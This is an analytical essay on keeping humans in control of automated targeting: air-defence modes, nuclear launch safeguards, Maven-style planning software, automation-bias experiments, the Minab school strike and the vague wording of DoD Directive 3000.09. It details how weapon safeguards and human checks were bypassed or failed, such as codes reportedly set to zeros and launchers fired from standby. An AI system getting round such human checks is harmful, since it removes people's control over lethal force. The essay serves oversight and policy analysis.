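An approval can cover one shot, a list of targets, or every target of a certain kind within a set area and period. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The operator can select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but a type of target, such as one model of tank, is too general. An officer who approves an attack on eight tanks parked beside a bridge has therefore selected the targets, but if the officer approves an attack on any tank of that model within ten kilometres until dawn, the weapon selects them.

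The directive also requires the operator's display to make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform by itself. The display must show the system's status, and there must be clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

Approvals become outdated as conditions in the target area change. For example, if there is a 2% chance each hour that civilians will move into the area, the chance that they have arrived is 2% an hour after the approval and 38% after a day. The directive requires weapons to finish an engagement within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, and otherwise to stop or get further input from the operator, but it sets no maximum number of hours.

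Sometimes a person can withdraw approval after the weapon has left the aircraft. In April 1999 the crew of an American F-15E launched a missile at the reported position of a Serbian radar and steered it using the picture from a sensor in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clear enough to show what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the missile into an empty field.

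CNAS's *Autonomous weapons operational risk* (2016) uses this case to separate three jobs the officer did at once: guiding the weapon, judging whether the target was worth the harm, and stopping an attack that had gone wrong. A satellite-guided bomb guides itself, and its crew can do the other two jobs only if they can see the target and have a link to the bomb.

### When nobody answers

In consent mode a strike goes ahead only if an officer approves it, and in veto mode it goes ahead unless an officer rejects it. In the invented strike cell, software proposes 60 engagements an hour, three of them wrong. A full check, which is assumed to catch any error, takes three minutes, so one officer can check 20 an hour. In consent mode the other 40 are blocked, and the cell loses about 38 valid strikes. In veto mode all 40 go ahead, about 38 of them valid and two wrong. Veto mode is therefore better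 only if the harm from one wrong strike is less than 19 times the value of one valid strike.

Veto mode may well pass that test for a ship under missile attack, because any missile it fails to engage could sink the ship. It is much less likely to pass when the targets are vehicles near a village, because a wrong strike could kill a family, while a valid target that the cell misses today may still be there tomorrow.

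Silence can also mean that the enemy has jammed the radio link. CNAS describes three ways to program an uncrewed vehicle for a jammed link. A "fail-safe" vehicle attacks only targets that a human has already authorised, and defends itself only by non-lethal means such as jamming. A "fail-dangerous" vehicle also attacks only authorised targets, but may use limited lethal force to defend itself. A "fail-deadly" vehicle may also attack targets that no human has authorised.

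Even the first of these isn't strictly a failsafe, because the vehicle can still use force after losing contact. The human's earlier approval stands, and nobody can withdraw it. A stricter design would cancel all approvals when the link fails, but then an enemy could stop every attack by jamming the link. CNAS accepts that fail-deadly behaviour may sometimes put friendly forces at less risk overall, but thinks militaries should first weigh the possibility of accidents and hacking.

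The operator's distance from the weapon also affects whether they can stop it. A crew aboard a ship can physically disable a gun that is firing at the wrong targets. Someone supervising from a distance has to stop it through software, which the fault or hacker that caused the problem may also have disabled.

### Air and missile defence

Weapons that can fire without a person approving each shot have been in service for decades. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists Patriot and the Navy's Aegis system and Phalanx gun among them. The operator's job depends on the setting.

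| System | Setting | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | Manual | Works out the shot and fires |
| Aegis | Semi-Auto | Fires after the computer has worked out part of the shot |
| Aegis | Auto SM | Fires at threats that the computer has identified |
| Aegis | Auto-Special | Watches, and can stop the engagement |
| Patriot | Semi-automatic | Authorises each engagement |
| Patriot | Automatic | Watches, and can stop the engagement |
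| Phalanx | Manual | Fires when the computer recommends it |
| Phalanx | Automatic | Leaves everything from search to kill assessment to the computer |

Aegis links a warship's radars, computers and missiles. The crew write rules in advance that tell the computer what to do with any radar track that meets certain conditions. The Navy calls these rules doctrine. In *Army of None*, his book on autonomous weapons, Paul Scharre describes watching a crew demonstrate Aegis's settings against simulated threats. Firing manually took under a minute, and Semi-Auto took less than half as long. In Auto-Special, the missile launched within a few seconds.

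Auto-Special could not fire until an officer turned a key from red to green. On red, the weapons received no voltage, so no software fault could have launched one. The key worked in consent mode because nothing could happen until somebody turned it. On green, Auto-Special worked in veto mode and could engage every track that fitted the rules.

The officer turned the key back to red as soon as the missile launched, which limited a standing permission to a single shot. This limit depended on the crew's habit and training, because the hardware would have let them leave the key on green all day. In a last demonstration, they let Auto-Special fire and then aborted the missile in flight.

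Aegis crews also test their rules when their ship arrives in a new area. They run the system for a while with the rules switched on and the weapons off, to see what the computer would have engaged. In his 2018 book, Scharre credits this sort of care with preventing another accident like the one in 1988, when the Aegis cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Another Aegis cruiser has since shot down an American fighter, as described in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

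Patriot offers a similar choice, but the Army left fewer of the decisions to its operators than the Navy did with very similar technology. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told units not to use automatic mode. The mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar would have been a target. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, and Hawley complains that its automatic mode gives operators few points at which to influence an engagement. Army guidance from 2002 nevertheless made automatic the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

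During the 2003 war, Patriot commanders improvised a second check. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. This was in effect their own version of the Aegis key, except that "ready" sounded like preparation. An officer responded to a false missile track by ordering the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare, but a launcher fired and the missile destroyed a US Navy jet. The officer might not have given the order if the console had warned that the next action would fire a missile, as the directive's rule on displays now seems to require.

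Close-in guns are a ship's last defence and have the least time to stop a threat. In automatic mode, Phalanx finds the threat, fires and assesses whether it has destroyed the target. The Ship Self-Defense System, which coordinates several of a ship's weapons, can either recommend an engagement to operators or, in automatic mode, fire the weapons itself, according to *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, a training text.

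C-RAM, which protects US bases from rockets and mortar shells, shows that a very fast defence can still require human authorisation. Its radars find and track the incoming round, and its software marks off a no-fire zone around each friendly aircraft. An operator then confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar shell and that the airspace is clear, and presses a button to authorise the shot. Either the software or the operator can block an engagement, so mistakenly firing at an aircraft should require both to fail.

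CNAS compares the C-RAM operator to the circuit breakers that halt trading when share prices fall too fast, because the operator can reconsider between shots and so keep one mistake from automatically leading to the next. But at least 30 countries have defences with modes that fire without waiting for an operator's approval, since a large enough salvo could overwhelm anyone who had to approve each shot.

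Physical controls can confirm that somebody has turned a key or pressed a button, but not that the order was real. The Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap* describes an accident aboard a US warship in which a crew member heard from a colleague that the situation was "real world" and didn't check with the officers in charge. Acting on that one mistaken answer, the crew worked through every physical safeguard, setting the launcher's switches to "arm", turning its safety plugs to "operate" and engaging the "firing authorized" button.

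### Nuclear weapons

US nuclear forces authenticate launch orders. Only the president can order a nuclear strike. He proves his identity to a military command centre with codes from a card he carries, and the centre sends a coded order to the crews. The crews compare it with codes from a locked safe and don't launch unless they match. Authentication proves who sent the order, but not that the warning behind it was accurate or that the president was right to give it.

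The two-person rule guards against someone acting alone. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and two officers in a Minuteman missile launch centre must turn their keys together, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. The rule doesn't extend to the president, who can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement, so it gives much less protection against a rash leader.

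A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, where allied troops guarded or would have used some of them. Later versions shut down after too many wrong guesses. A higher headquarters holds the code, so a crew that has the weapon can't use it alone, even with both keys.

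American missile submarines went without comparable locks for decades. A submerged submarine is hard to reach by radio, and the Navy worried that its crew might receive a valid order but not the code to unlock the weapons. Until the 1990s, the Navy relied on procedure and on the number of people an unauthorised launch would have required. It then added a control that needs a code from outside the submarine.

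The submarines illustrate what political scientists call the always/never dilemma. For deterrence to work, nuclear weapons must always be ready to fire on command, but they must never go off by accident or without authority. Suppose each of two officers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning a key without a valid order, and a 1 in 100 chance of failing to turn it when there is one. If a launch requires both keys, the chance of a wrongful launch is 1 in a million, but the chance of failing to launch when ordered is about 1 in 50. If either key is enough, the chance of failing to launch falls to 1 in 10,000, but the chance of a wrongful launch rises to about 1 in 500.

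These invented odds hold only if the two officers make mistakes independently. Two people in the same room who have received the same false order are likely to make the same mistake, so the real chance that both do would be higher than one in a million.

*Army of None* reports that Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied the safety record of the US nuclear arsenal, concluded that it is effectively impossible to keep nuclear weapons always ready to launch and never allow an accidental or unauthorised detonation. He had expected to find that well-run organisations could do both, but instead found a long series of close calls. Procedures can also fail while the locks on the weapons stay intact. In 2007 a B-52 flew between two American bases with six nuclear weapons aboard, without the pilots or crew knowing. Nobody discovered the weapons until the next day.

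The code lock on Minuteman missiles may once have protected nothing, though this is disputed. Bruce Blair, a launch officer in the early 1970s who later researched nuclear command, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the codes to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. He said the codes stayed that way until 1977 and that, under his launch checklist, crews had to make sure the panel showed only zeros. The Air Force later told Congress that it had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman.

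The public evidence is largely Blair's account and that denial. If he was right, every missile had a working lock but the whole crew knew the code, a flaw that inspecting the hardware alone would not have revealed. Preventing unauthorised launch would then have depended on the two keys and the authentication of orders.

If no valid order arrives, the crews don't launch. An enemy might therefore hope to prevent retaliation by destroying the leadership first, which is one reason governments have considered pre-delegation, giving officers authority in advance.

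In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The host of CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* recalled their statement and described an emerging view that AI will influence nuclear decisions whether or not leaders realise it. A president with sole control of the launch codes could still be choosing from options that a program had ranked.

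### Planning software

Planning software normally starts in consent mode, because a proposed target stays on the screen until someone acts on it. In the version of Maven that Probasco studied, a request waited if the approving officer was busy. If the officer approved it by mistake, the separate unit responsible for firing might still notice the error.

Most of this protection comes from procedure. An approval program can hide the "approve" button from anyone without the authority to use it, and record who pressed it and when. But whoever administers the program can change those permissions, and there is no key or voltage cut-off to stop a proposal that gets through by mistake. The directive's rules on displays and on time and area limits don't help much, because the directive covers only weapon systems. Even CSIS's broader proposed definition would exclude a program that waits for an officer's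 approval.

The Pentagon's unpublished April 2026 targeting doctrine holds commanders responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of strikes in their area, whatever automated tools they use. According to NDTV, it also warns that automation doesn't replace human thinking. These are instructions to people and don't make the software wait for human approval. The doctrine also says future warfare may be fast enough to require completely autonomous systems.

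Some targeting experts hope for more automatic checks. Software could compare a proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review, such as a school shown beside a supposed military building. This would resemble C-RAM's no-fire zones, except that those zones block the shot instead of prompting a review.

When a system connects an approved target directly to a weapon, as parts of Palantir's software reportedly can, the officer's click has the same function as the Aegis key. The officer may not realise this, because the button can look the same whether it sends a request to another unit or launches a missile.

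The table compares the designs by what holds each safeguard in place. The Maven row describes the version with a separate firing unit.

| Design | Physical | Code or software | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, Auto-Special | A key on red cuts the voltage to the weapons | The computer engages only tracks that fit the crew's rules | The crew turn the key back after a shot |
| Patriot, automatic | The crew can disable equipment on site | Launchers on standby do not fire | Officers must know what "ready" will do |
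| C-RAM | The crew can disable equipment on site | No shot without the operator's button, or into a no-fire zone | The operator checks the target and the sky |
| Minuteman | Two keys, too far apart for one person | The missile needs a code to launch | The crew authenticate the order |
| Maven | Nothing in the software itself | The program sends requests to the approving officer | The officer checks the target, and a separate unit fires |

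### One release or a whole plan

Traditionally, a commander who approves a course of action approves an intention, which the staff turn into orders. Other officers approve individual strikes as the plan unfolds. Planning software can combine these stages. Huang and colleagues' system produces timed orders for every aircraft, including when to fire. If someone connected such a system to real weapons, approving the plan could mean approving every shot in it.

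Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). One reason to think they are right is the number of weapon releases in a large plan. Suppose a plan contains 300 releases, each with a 99% chance of being correct. On average, three will be wrong, and if the errors are independent, there is only a 5% chance that none will be. Checking each release for three minutes would take 15 hours, while a commander who studies the plan for half an hour has an average of six seconds per release.

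Checking a random sample will often miss a small number of errors. In an hour, an officer can fully check 20 out of 300 releases, chosen at random. If three of the 300 are wrong, there is an 81% chance that the sample includes none of them.

Errors in a plan often share a cause, however, which can make them easier to find. If the software treats infrared weapons as usable under heavy cloud, as some tools did in the Air Force's DASH-2 experiment, it may repeat the mistake in dozens of weapon releases. An officer could catch them all at once by asking about the weather. Commanders should therefore spend some of their review time on a plan's assumptions, because a mistaken assumption can spoil far more releases than a wrong coordinate.

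In this respect, approving a plan is more like switching on Auto-Special than pressing the C-RAM button. The commander accepts reasons for future shots and has to trust that those reasons will still hold when the shots are fired. An attack on a fixed list of 300 buildings that a person has selected can still count as semi-autonomous under the directive. If the plan also has drones attack any launcher they find along the way, that part makes the drones autonomous weapons, and a commander reading quickly could miss the difference.

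Withdrawing approval from part of a plan is also harder. If bombers are due to fly through a gap that an earlier strike will open in the enemy's air defences, cancelling that strike puts the bombers in danger. An officer who has doubts about one target may then have to choose between letting the strike go ahead and halting much of the operation.

A commander can approve the plan and still require separate consent for each release. If the 300 releases are spread over five hours, they come at the same pace as the strike cell's proposals, so three officers could check them all. Without separate consent, those three officers are not needed, but nobody rechecks the last target in the five hours between the commander's approval and its release.

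## How well people catch a machine's errors before approving

An authorisation step protects people only if the officer catches the software's mistakes. The strike-cell examples have so far assumed that a full check catches every error. Without that assumption, the number of wrong strikes an officer approves is

proposals × error rate × share of errors missed

The cell's software makes 60 proposals an hour and 5% are wrong, which gives three errors an hour. Officers who catch 80% of the errors let 0.6 through each hour, and officers who catch 30% let 2.1 through. Over a ten-hour day, that adds up to 6 wrong strikes for the first group and 21 for the second. Developers would have to cut the software's error rate from 5% to about 1.4% to make up for the weaker officers.

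Real software may be wrong more often than the hypothetical 5%. Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60% of the time, according to Defense Department data cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). Staff presumably discard many of these misidentifications before anyone proposes a strike. If they discarded none, officers who caught 80% of the errors would approve 4.8 wrong strikes an hour.

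Officers also reject some valid proposals. If the officers who catch 80% of errors wrongly reject 10% of the 57 valid proposals, each hour they block 2.4 wrong strikes and 5.7 valid ones, so about 70% of their rejections are mistakes. Their check is worth having if one wrong strike does more harm than about 2.4 valid strikes do good, but a commander who saw only the 70% figure might tell them to trust the software more.

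### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubt. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement, sometimes despite evidence that the machine is more reliable.

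Reliable software can make automation bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose developers cut the strike cell's error rate from 5% to 1%, but the officers relax and catch only 20% of errors instead of 80%. Wrong strikes would fall only from 0.6 an hour to 0.48.

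### What the experiments found

Most experiments on this ask people to make a judgement, show them advice and count how often they change their minds. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, did this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, asking them to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. Participants had seven or ten seconds for each picture. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then made a recommendation that was right or wrong at random.

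People with the least background in AI changed their answers 20% of the time after AI advice. The rate was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. But changing an answer was often right, because about half of the advice was correct. Participants had averaged only 53% in the practice rounds, when guessing would have scored about 50%, so many had good reason to listen to an adviser.

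Military training may help. In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier study. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%. The cadets had scored much higher in practice, 77% against 52%, but the gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for that. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested, but whether the adviser was human made little difference to them.

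The 8% figure understates how many of the AI's errors got past the cadets, because it leaves out pictures on which a cadet had already made the same mistake as the AI. If the cadets were as accurate in the test as in practice, they got 23% of the pictures wrong on their own. Adding the 8% who switched brings the share of the AI's errors that went uncorrected to about 31%. This rough estimate is probably low, since the practice rounds had no time limit.

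Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates their distrust, because the sample sizes suggest that it includes people who kept an answer that already agreed with the advice.

People deferred to the machine much more often in a simulated drone mission. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, briefly showed 135 people a series of images marked as containing enemies or civilians, then asked them to recall the mark on one of them. A humanoid robot, which had told them it could make mistakes, then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their answers 58% of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. Reversing the same share of answers blindly would have cut it to about 46%, so people could tell good advice from bad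 to some extent.

In an Australian study, by contrast, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues had 81 officer cadets watch video clips as if they were operating a remote-controlled gun, and decide whether to shoot a person who appeared. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* reports that AI labels on the screen made no significant difference, whether they were right or wrong. The object the person carried mattered far more. In one set of clips, the modelled chance of a correct decision was 94% when the person had a rifle and 32% when he had an oddly shaped camera. With blurred footage, the figures were 87% and 20%. The cadets mostly felt sure they had decided correctly, even when they hadn't.

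*Black Box Warfare*, the newest large experiment, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. It found strong evidence of distrust, especially when a strike would cause heavy civilian harm (abstract reproduced in Schneier, 2026, *AI for Military Support*). Shereshevsky, a co-author, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, and that the difference disappeared when they received more detailed information. Shereshevsky found no automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

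That result doesn't show how many errors the participants would have caught. An officer can distrust software more than a human analyst and still approve its mistakes. If more detail makes officers approve more strikes, it helps only when the extra approvals are for valid targets.

These findings are easier to reconcile if people take advice when they are unsure and ignore it when they feel certain. In the drone experiment, people who reversed an answer had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. The Australian cadets trusted what they saw, but their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. An officer may therefore overrule a correct warning when feeling certain, or accept a false identification when feeling unsure.

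Advice can also change what people consider acceptable. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 American cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then asked them how to divide losses between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. After advice to minimise total deaths, 48% changed their answers, with almost the same share for robot and human advisers. Of those 30 cadets, 28 changed again after the adviser recommended protecting civilians. Every cadet received advice, so some may have changed their answers only because somebody asked them again. Even so, an officer's decision may depend partly on which consideration the software presents last.

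Few of these experiments lasted long enough for habits to form. According to Defense One (2026), researchers at the Wharton business school found in January 2026 that people using language models spent less and less time checking the answers, and even relied on answers they knew were wrong. If officers do the same, a test on their first day with a program will overestimate how many errors they catch after a month.

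### Cases from war

The cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, mistakenly overruled it. A US military inquiry found that the ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending.

In the Patriot accidents of 2003, the automation was wrong and the operators didn't stop it. Horowitz and Kahn attribute two of them, which killed three people, partly to failures in the systems that track aircraft and distinguish friend from foe, and partly to the Army's default to automatic operation. A British inquiry into one of the accidents, the loss of a Tornado jet, found that the crew had about a minute to decide and that their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. Operators did not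 know in advance whether to trust the machine more, which might have saved the airliner, or less, which might have saved the jets.

Lavender, an Israeli program, scores how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group, according to NZ Herald. *Black Box Warfare*, as quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's post, says Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets early in the Gaza campaign and that many operators reportedly approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. At that pace, one person could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, compared with 1,850 hours at three minutes each.

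The Israeli army has denied using AI to identify militants and says that analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports that decisions took only seconds were probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders required before treating someone as a target. If they are right, the most important human decision may have been where to set that threshold. A later reviewer can correct a bad threshold only by looking at the evidence behind the score. NZ Herald reports that briefings to senior leaders didn't include how staff had obtained the intelligence.

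On 28 February 2026 two American missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. In interviews for the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon inquiry blamed old intelligence, rushed planning, overreliance on AI and cuts to the staff who protect civilians.

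The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that an intelligence analyst noted changes there as early as 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that, according to officials, some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Staff may therefore have relied on Maven for a check that nobody had promised it would make.

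The reporting does not establish that software decided to attack the school. In March, members of Congress asked whether a human had verified the target. In October, retired General David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry, and AI's role remained unresolved. The database error does show that a human check can fail even when someone carries it out, because an officer who checked the proposal against the same database would have relied on the same incorrect information.

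### Plans that experts can't judge

An officer can recognise a school in a photograph, but a clever plan may look like a mistake to everyone qualified to assess it. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol shocked the experts watching. Fan Hui, the European champion, at first thought it was a bad move. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Commentators later treated it as the move that won the game.

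Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, expects planning software to produce moves like Move 37, which he calls "unpredictable brilliance". In his example, the software recommends sending a tank into a town where a commander would normally send soldiers on foot. It may have calculated that enemy infantry are unlikely to be nearby and that the tank can reach a bridge before the enemy digs in. If the commander can't see those calculations, the plan looks likely to lose the tank.

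Suppose that out of 100 surprising plans, 70 are brilliant and 30 are blunders, and the commander can't tell them apart. Approving them all lets through all 30 blunders, and rejecting them all loses the 70 brilliant ones. Approving half at random stops about half of each. The commander can change how many surprising plans go ahead, but on average 30% of those approved will still be blunders.

The program's record helps, but only a little when there have been few trials. A program whose surprising plans are right 80% of the time has about a 38% chance of succeeding in at least nine of ten trials, so a commander could easily mistake it for one that is right 90% of the time or more.

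If the software shows its assumptions, a commander can still check them without understanding the whole plan. In the tank example, a local patrol may have seen enemy infantry in the town an hour ago, which would be a good reason to reject the plan however clever it is. But checking assumptions can't reveal a better plan that the software never showed. War on the Rocks (2026) calls this problem the "triage trap", in which the software presents a single best target, so the commander can't weigh the alternatives it filtered out.

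### Who takes the blame

If an officer approves a plan that nobody could have judged, it's hard to say what the officer did wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that operators who had little control over a failure often take the blame anyway, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. She calls these operators "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

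In Simpson's extreme example, an operator must hold down a button while a ship's gun engages 1,000 targets in five seconds. The operator is in the loop but can't judge 200 targets a second. Simpson thinks holding the operator liable for a mistake would be exploitative, though a military might find it convenient.

Simpson argues that responsibility should move to the institutions that approve and regulate the software, and that a commander who uses it as instructed should not be blamed. That seems right for the operator who presses the button. But applying it to every approval would remove one reason to check carefully, and Simpson accepts that sometimes nobody would be to blame. Under a narrower rule, officers would be blamed only for errors they could have found with the time and information they had. An officer who ignored a clear picture of a playground would then be at fault, but not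 one who had six seconds and no picture.

The Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine holds commanders responsible and directs the military to avoid over-relying on AI output without human oversight. The passages NDTV quotes don't distinguish between approving a strike and being able to find mistakes, so a commander could comply by assigning someone to approve every strike without giving that person the means to check it.

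### When a person and a machine do better together

People make many mistakes without software. The staff in the Air Force's DASH-3 experiment produced viable plans less than half the time, and the Australian cadets were often ready to shoot a man with a camera. David Whetham and Kenneth Payne, writing for Defence in Depth, point out that machines don't get tired or angry and that a network of them could learn from one mistake. They think machines might make better ethical decisions than people in most situations.

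Whetham and Payne worry more about the exceptions, when the criteria for using force are met but using it would be a mistake. In 1982 Admiral Woodward, who commanded the British fleet in the Falklands war, had permission to shoot down an aircraft approaching on an apparently hostile course. He held fire, and it turned out to be a Brazilian airliner. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov likewise refused to believe a false warning of an American nuclear attack. Whetham and Payne doubt that anyone knows how to build a machine that keeps checking after every criterion for firing has been met. Their examples are persuasive about rare disasters, but people also remember them because the human was right, whereas on the Vincennes human judgement overruled correct information.

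Even if software makes fewer mistakes per target than people do, it can cause more wrongful strikes in total. Shereshevsky imagines a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If we add hypothetical error rates of 10% for people and 1% for the software, a force that struck every target would make 10 wrongful strikes a year with the human process and about 183 with the software.

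A person and a machine together can outperform either alone, but only if the person can tell when to defer to the machine. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Suppose an officer and a program each sort the same 1,000 objects into enemy and civilian. The officer is right 72% of the time, as people were in the drone experiment, and the program is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on the right answer 648 times and on the wrong one 28 times. They disagree on the other 324 objects, where the program is right 252 times and the officer 72 times.

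An officer who gives way in 58% of the disagreements, without being able to tell when the program is right, gets about 824 cases right, which is better than the officer alone but worse than the program alone. The rate of giving way that ruined people's accuracy with a robot answering at random is too low with a good program. To beat the program's 900, an officer who accepts its answer in 90% of the disagreements where it is right must also keep their own answer in at least 26 of the 72 where it is wrong.

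None of the experiments described here tested people alone, capable software alone, and the two together on the same targets. They give some idea of when people follow advice, but they don't show whether a trained officer with real evidence could reach the 26.

Officers are more likely to catch a program's error when they have information the program lacks, for example from a recent photograph or a call to a nearby patrol. Forming an opinion before seeing the program's answer may also help, since Kahn and colleagues cite research that the best remedies for automation bias encourage people to verify a system's output independently.

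Software can also check the officer. Suppose a second program in the strike cell reviews the officer's approvals and also catches 80% of errors. If its misses are unrelated to the officer's, wrong strikes fall from 0.6 an hour to 0.12. If it misses the same errors, the rate stays at 0.6. After the Minab strike, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, according to Hindustan Times. Such tools could catch another outdated record if they compare it with recent images, but not if they only consult the same database.

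## How rules on human control come to be vague

An officer with a recent image and three minutes to study it will probably catch more errors than one who has neither. A rule could guarantee both, but the main US rule, Directive 3000.09, only requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't specify how long anyone must spend examining a target or what evidence they must review.

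Officials have also described the directive as stricter than it is. In June 2026, a Pentagon official claimed the directive states that "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The current text, from 2023, contains no such statement and doesn't use the phrase "human in the loop". Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the directive did not require a human in the loop and that the phrase appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy.

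### What the directive requires

Ash Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first version of the directive in 2012. Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, called the new version "not a major policy change" and said the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The text grew from 15 pages to 24. Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon had added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews, but no major new limits on autonomous weapons.

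The Department of Defense's design rules are fairly detailed. They require clear displays, limits on the time and area of an engagement, protection against tampering, and technology and data sources that staff can audit and explain. Testers must show that the weapon works against "adaptive adversaries" who take realistic countermeasures.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials at two stages. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. They check, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgment and takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before any unit can use the weapon, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the three officials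 decide again. By then, developers must have shown that operators can exercise that judgment and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely enemy countermeasures change substantially.

The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
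- weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they fire only at equipment
- weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, also under supervision and only against equipment
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment

The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review in urgent cases. The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or any autonomous system that isn't a weapon system. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having a policy, but called the directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security concerns.

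### Adjectives without a measure

The US government left "appropriate" open on purpose. In an August 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it called the word "a flexible term" because the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The Congressional Research Service adds that human judgment means broad involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it.

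The term is so flexible that it is hard to show that anyone has broken the rule. An officer who spends six seconds on each strike and one who spends three minutes could both claim an appropriate level of judgment, and nothing in the directive would settle whether either was right. The directive also requires developers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" without saying what level is acceptable. In the invented strike cell, officers who catch 80% of the software's errors still approve 0.6 wrong strikes an hour. If a commander found that rate acceptable and a lawyer disagreed, both could cite the directive in support.

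The directive does make officials responsible for supplying measures. The under secretary for research must oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", and must work with the Pentagon's chief AI officer on "concrete, testable requirements" for implementing the department's AI ethics principles and its Responsible AI pathway, a plan for carrying out those principles. A general rule supplemented by specific numbers would be sensible, provided someone sets the numbers.

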